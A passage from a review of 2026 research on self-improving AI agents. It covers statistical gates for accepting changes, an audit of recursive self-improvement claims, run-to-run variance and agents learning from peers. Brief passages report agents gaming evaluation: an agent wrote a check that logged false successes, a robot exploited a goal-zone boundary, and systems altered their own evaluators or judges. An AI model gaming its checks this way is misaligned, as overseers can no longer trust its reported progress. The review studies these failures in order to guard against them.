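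In the other experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied at random. Agents that kept every change that raised their score accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these did not help, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well in both experiments, so the results mainly support requiring statistical evidence for each change, rather than betting in particular.

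### Certifying a round or refuting a lesson

Two papers from November 2026 extend such gates. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present BranchCert, a method that compares a batch of changes with the current version. It accepts one change, finds that none is good enough, or reports that the budget ran out. It uses anytime-valid tests, which let it stop early, and divides one error limit among all rounds. With a limit of 5% for the whole run, the first round gets 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the eighth 0.05%.

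Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own prompt in six runs of eight rounds, with eight proposals per round. An acceptable prompt had to gain at least 2 points on 1,500 maths problems and lose no more than 2 on 1,500 general questions. To judge the proposals, BranchCert needed only 19.4% of the 27,000 possible scores per round, and it made no wrong decisions. In 41 of the 48 rounds, it concluded that no proposal was good enough. An acceptance test that tried each proposal on tiny samples, including three maths problems, accepted an inadequate one in 57.8% of its trials.

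BranchCert's guarantee covers only the 3,000 tasks in the test, so a prompt could still work only on those tasks. The researchers therefore checked the final prompts on new tasks, where maths scores rose by 4.9 points on average, with a standard error of 1.9.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, look for cases where a change fails. They study lessons that agents draw from a single episode and store in memory. For example, a shopping agent might learn to fix a wrong address by cancelling the order and placing it again. That lesson would do harm if the item had sold out in the meantime.

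The FGSE method turns each lesson into a hypothesis that states when it applies, what to do, what should happen and how to check it. The agent temporarily tries the lesson on 8 tasks where it should help, 16 designed to refute it and 16 that the agent can already do. The agent then stores the lesson, rejects it, or narrows its conditions and tests it once more.

In one analysis, FGSE stored 104 of 380 lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped on the intended tasks but failed an average of 22.8% of the refutation tasks. Of the stored lessons, 3.6% were harmful, compared with 10.6% when the researchers left out the refutation tasks.

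Sixteen refutation tasks is still a small sample. The default rule allows a failure rate of at most 5%, so one failure in 16 is enough to reject a lesson. But a lesson that fails in 10% of such situations would still pass all 16 tasks 18.5% of the time (0.9¹⁶). Tang and colleagues' theorem covers a stricter gate than the default rule, based on confidence bounds. To be 95% confident that a lesson fails less than 5% of the time, an agent would need at least 59 tasks without a failure.

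The two methods can give different results for the same change. A prompt that solves 200 new maths problems and breaks 100 old ones meets BranchCert's requirement for maths, because only the net gain counts. FGSE would probably reject it for damaging existing skills. FGSE also needs tasks whose results a program can check. It would have been hard to apply to the AI Village agents' belief that a charity was using their website, because only the charity could confirm this.

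### The costs of a strict gate

Strict gates reject many real improvements. PACE can accept a change only if the new version wins at least eight more tasks than it loses, which is a gain of 20 points on a test of 40 tasks. When ZayxShawn planted an improvement worth about 18 points, agents using PACE gained 14 on average. Agents that kept every higher score gained all 18, but 17% of the changes they accepted did not help.

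Gao and colleagues compared several gates on three sets of tasks with two models. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious harm, while SGM-B limits the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. The table averages results across the six combinations of task set and model.

| Gate | Accepted changes that did not help | Real improvements accepted | Final gain (points) |
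|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every higher score | 45.6% | 50.6% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 8.4% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 14.3% | 24.8 |
| SGM-B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

PACE and TRUST lost little by rejecting most real improvements, probably because a few large ones provided most of the gain. Some of the improvements that the first gate accepted may also have only repaired earlier damage. TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. With the settings in these tests, the guarantee would allow up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lower performance by 10 points or more.

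Better statistics cannot remove this trade-off completely. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in the most general case, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Exhaustive checking works if both the evaluation and the number of proposals have fixed limits, but only for the score the gate measures.

A hidden test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Even a yes-or-no answer gives the agent some information about the hidden tasks, so its later changes can come to suit those tasks by accident. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) handle this by counting every sequence of answers the agent could have received. With eight proposals per round, 99 rounds with three acceptances could produce about 80 million sequences. Their gate, REUSE, divides its error limit among all the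 comparisons these sequences could lead to, so it requires stronger evidence as the run goes on.

The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is about

√(2d × ln(2/δ)/n),

where n is the number of hidden tasks, d is the share of tasks on which the two versions differ, and δ is the error limit for one comparison. With 2,000 tasks, a d of 10% and an overall error limit of 5%, this is 2.7 points in the first round. By round 100, after three acceptances, it has risen to 6.0 points.

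Sun and colleagues tested the gates on agents that improved a program for classifying forest cover, in 30 runs of 200 rounds. Keeping the best scorer led to 75 false acceptances, a test similar to PACE led to 4, and REUSE led to none. A gate that divided its error limit equally among all comparisons also made no false acceptances, but its programs gained only 2.35 points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE. REUSE is more lenient in early rounds, when large improvements are easier to find. Keeping the best scorer gained 7.04 points despite its 75 false acceptances, so the lucky changes did little lasting harm in this case.

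REUSE's guarantee holds only if the hidden tasks are not used to develop the agent and the agent learns from the gate only which changes were accepted. For a related gate, *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) does not establish whether a guarantee for the whole run still holds when the agent adapts its proposals to the test.

Tests may stay useful longer than the worst-case theory suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites evidence that machine-learning benchmarks often remain useful after heavy reuse. Replacing the hidden tasks every round would avoid the problem, but, as ZayxShawn points out, agents rarely have a steady supply of new tasks with known answers.

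## An audit of published self-improvement claims

Gates such as PACE and REUSE test whether a change has made an agent better at its tasks. Many researchers now claim *recursive self-improvement*, in which an agent also gets better at improving itself and each gain makes the next one easier to find. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined the published evidence for such claims. Most researchers had tested the final agent, but very few had tested the *improver*, the part of the system that proposes changes.

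### What the audit examined

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers whose title or abstract mentioned recursive self-improvement or a close variant. As of 17 October 2026, they found 173, including 106 that had appeared since 1 September. They excluded surveys, theory and other papers without a working system, which left 114. In 90 of these, the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving. The counts below refer to those 90 unless otherwise stated.

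For each paper, the auditors recorded 30 items, including what the system could change, what its developers claimed, which tasks they used for the final test and how many times they repeated the whole process. In 90% of the papers, the developers tested the final agent on something beyond the development tasks, although some did not make clear how separate the tests were. In 26 papers, the developers claimed to have produced a better improver. They made some relevant comparison in 23 of these, but they ran an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget in only 4.

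A language model did most of the coding, and its first attempt was wrong on about 19% of the items in a random sample of 30 papers. A person coded the same papers independently, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174. Chen and colleagues then revised their rules, but nobody checked most of the remaining codes one by one. The count of 4 is more reliable because a second coder assessed all the improver comparisons without seeing the first codes. The audit also covers only what researchers reported, so a test's absence from a paper doesn't show that the system failed it.

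### Why a better agent may be a worse improver

Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks and agent B solves 40. Each writes ten new versions of itself. A's versions solve 45 tasks on average and B's solve 55. A loop that keeps only the highest scorer would discard B, even though B is better at improving. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an earlier system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that addresses this problem. It evaluates an agent by the performance of all its descendants.

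The older *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) relied on the two abilities going together. Its developers argued that changing one's own code is a coding task, so a better coder is also better at self-improvement. A coding agent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, and a benchmark scores the new version. The system's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). The rise doesn't establish that the later agents were better improvers, because fixing a bug that someone has described is different from working out what an agent lacks. The system did give agents like B some chance of becoming parents, because it favoured agents with few descendants as well as high scorers.

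Growing gains would not show that improvers are getting better either. Chen and colleagues imagine two starting agents that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to the score of the first and 0.8 to the score of the second, perhaps because the second has a single bug that is easy to fix. If an early improver works on the first agent and a later improver works on the second, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equal. An improver can also get better while its gains shrink, because the agent is approaching the maximum score. To compare improvers, researchers therefore have to give them the same agent, not just agents with the same score.

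### Three ways to compare improvers

In a *same-start test*, researchers save an earlier and a later version of the improver, give both the same agent and the same budget, and test the agents they produce. If the later version's agent scores clearly higher, that shows the later version is better at improving that particular agent. Chen and colleagues report such a test of a system called MetaRSI. Starting from identical copies of one agent, the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated improver added 7.2.

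STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, is an early example from 2023. It uses a language model to improve code, including its own. Its developers gave the improver from each round the same tasks and initial solutions. The self-improved version did better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. These models are long out of date, but the result still shows that an improvement that helps with one model may not help with another.

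STOP and MetaRSI are two of the four papers with a proper same-start test. In another of the four, one model served as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Other models rated its results as improved, but its scores stayed flat on two benchmarks that a program could check.

Researchers can also compare two improvers directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which does AI research tasks such as training a model on a fixed budget. In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. But that human-built agent was the outer agent throughout the run, so the rise shows that a fixed improver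 made a better product.

To test the version accepted at step 47 as an improver, Srikanth and colleagues used it as the outer agent in place of the human-built one. They ran each outer agent three times for 50 steps, always starting from the same inner agent. The final grade averaged 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The researchers call this inconclusive because the runs varied and there were only three of each. The final grades were the same scores the loop had used to choose rewrites, because testing every final agent on new tasks would have cost too much.

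Even a clear win would have shown only that the discovered agent was a better improver than the human-built one. To learn whether the run had made the inner agent better at improving, researchers would have to test the step 0 and step 47 versions from the same starting point, and nobody has done that.

A third approach is to run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper did this, as did *Hyperagents* (2026), which describes the system's successor. The comparison can show whether letting the improver change is worthwhile over a run. It can't show that a later improver beats an earlier one, because the two runs soon have different agents to work on. In another experiment, *Hyperagents* transferred an evolved improver to new tasks but moved the agent that solves the tasks along with it, so Chen and colleagues did not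 count this as a same-start test.

### Luck, task order and repeated runs

Chen and colleagues work out how many changes a loop would accept on average if every proposal were exactly as good as the original agent and the scores differed only by chance. The second score has a 1 in 2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. With 99 proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is

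1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The three complete runs of AIDE² accepted 7, 2 and 4 rewrites, an average of 4.3. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a sustained trend, but the number of accepted rewrites is poor evidence of progress, although luck alone would probably produce fewer because many proposals are worse than the original. Their better evidence is that the evolved agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks that played no part in choosing the rewrites. Still, some of the changes the loop kept had no effect. One was supposed to stop the agent from picking solutions with lucky scores, but it never changed which solution the agent picked.

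Scores vary a lot even when an agent isn't learning. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), an agent without memory attempted 812 web tasks three times each. It solved 65.4% of them at least once and 43.3% every time, so its results were mixed on about 22% of the tasks.

Self-improvement can make early differences between runs larger. *SEAR* (2026) describes agents that control robots and save what they learn for later sessions. One agent wrote its own check of whether an object was in the right place. Every later session inherited this check, which reported 699 successes, 91% of them wrongly. That run scored 4.6%, while two others with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%. In a different experiment, two runs with the same setup ended 20.9 points apart.

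The order of the tasks can also affect results. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites tests of two self-improving methods whose results varied widely when researchers repeated the runs or shuffled the tasks. One likely reason is that an agent's early lessons affect everything it does later.

Nakayashiki also measured how a single unlucky result affects the next decision. In 256 invented situations, a model chose between two tools. A log showed that one had worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The better tool had just failed by chance, and the model had written a lesson about the failure. With this lesson in memory, 11 models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.4% when they had an irrelevant note instead. Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

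Some of these choices may have been reasonable. The lesson's effect was about 18 points when the models couldn't tell from the log whether one failure made another more likely, and 4 points when they could tell that it didn't. Changing the instructions also helped. The models chose the worse tool only 3.1% of the time when they could write that nothing needed to change and got the same instructions after successes and failures.

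### Improving alone or by watching others

Most self-evolving agents learn only from their own attempts, but agents in a shared arena could also learn from one another. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *SAGE*, a framework unrelated to the acceptance gate of the same name. In the social condition, agents running on five different models could read the histories of everyone's earlier attempts. In the solo condition, one agent saw only its own history but got as many attempts per round as the whole group, so that the group couldn't win simply by trying more often.

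Results depended on the task and the model. On the only machine-learning research task tested, seeing other agents' work made no clear difference. In DrugWars, a trading game with changing prices, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 did better with access to their peers' histories, and Kimi K2.5 did worse. The agent that did best alone also had the largest drop in performance when it could see others' histories.

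More information was not always better. In another DrugWars experiment, Pan and colleagues varied what the agents could see of earlier rounds. These are the average scores of the five agents:

| What agents could see | Average score |
|---|---|
| The previous winner's full game | 55 |
| Rankings and scores only | 43 |
| Everyone's full games | 39 |
| A written summary | 33 |
| Nothing | 28 |

Rankings are a simple form of reputation, and here they were more useful than complete records. Similarly, CoopEval's agents cooperated no more when given the fuller record than when given the basic one. But the order in the table is uncertain. Gemini's high scores account for most of the top entry's lead over rankings, and DeepSeek scored lower when given everyone's games than when given nothing, which is hard to reconcile with its gains in the main comparison.

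Pan and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek had learned to beat one particular opponent, Doubao, in the board game Splendor. They kept Doubao's name and public history but secretly had other models play in its place. DeepSeek's advantage shrank, which they interpret as evidence of a strategy aimed at Doubao, although they conclude in the abstract that agents improved in general. A simpler explanation is that the replacements may have been better players.

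Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, made a stricter comparison by counting every token the agents used. Groups of five agents running on the same model wrote and revised their own instructions. Agents in the social groups could also copy a peer's instructions. With equal token use, the social groups were ahead by 0.14 percentage points with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 with GLM-5.3-Flash, and neither difference was statistically significant.

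Learning from peers creates its own social dilemma. Searching for a better method takes more tokens than copying one, so each agent gains by leaving the search to others. If they all do this, nobody finds anything new to copy. In a simpler game with 25 options of unknown value, 93% of the options that GPT-OSS-20B agents copied were better than anything they had found themselves. Yet their groups tried fewer options than solo agents and earned about half as much per token. A hand-written algorithm did gain from watching peers in the same game, so useful information was available.

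The same narrowing occurred when agents wrote their own instructions. By the end, the five GPT-OSS-120B agents in a social group were all using descendants of a single early revision, while solo agents had nearly five separate lines of descent. When agents looked at their peers also mattered, at least for GLM. Its agents finished 2.4 points higher when they looked once in each quarter of the run than when they looked only in the first ten rounds, before there was much worth copying.

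Sharing may work better when developers build it into the system. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), pairs of agents share their experience when producing the next pair. The paper reports that this method scored 71.0% on a software benchmark, compared with 56.7% for agents that evolved separately. The two methods created similar numbers of agents but may not have used the same number of tokens.

### What an outside checker needs

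To check a self-improvement claim, someone outside the project needs saved copies of the earlier and later improvers, tasks that neither has seen, equal budgets, several complete runs and a grader that the agent can't change. The table shows how often researchers reported three of these. The 29 papers that people checked include a few whose researchers did not call their system recursively self-improving.

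| Reported in the paper | All 90 papers | 29 papers checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks that played no part in choosing changes | 60% | 41% |
| A comparison at an equal budget | 37% | 34% |
| At least two complete runs, each with a separate final test | 22% | 14% |

Repeats are the rarest of the three, and one obvious reason is the time they take. The AIDE² improver test would have taken about 24 days of running time at the pace of its first run, and it was still too small to be conclusive.

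Passing tests on unseen tasks does not always show that a system has improved. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics project in which changes kept passing tests on new scenes for 123 rounds, but the robot never completed its target task. It had learned to stop exactly on the edge of the zone that counted as reaching the object. People had also repaired the system about twice for every change it accepted. Comparisons that give each system an equal budget should count these repairs, along with tokens and failed proposals.

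In 14 of the 90 papers, the system could change its own evaluator, and in 8 of those the researchers reported no fixed outside standard for the changes. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system that checks new evaluators against a fixed standard, but its evolved proof-writing agent beat a human-designed one only when the system's own grader was on the judging panel. Without that grader, the evolved agent scored 4.03 and the human-designed one scored 4.08.

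A judge from another company may not be independent enough either. In a study that Chen and colleagues cite, training raised the share of a model's answers that its own judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers. A program is a safer choice when it can check the result.

Outsiders need saved versions above all to test the improver. Only 4 of the 26 papers that claimed a better improver included a same-start comparison at an equal budget, and the audit did not record how many teams released the copies others would need to run one. Saving an agent's code is easy, but running it again also requires the model it ran on. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had to rebuild the Grok town with a newer model because the original was no longer available, and a saved improver could become untestable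 for the same reason.
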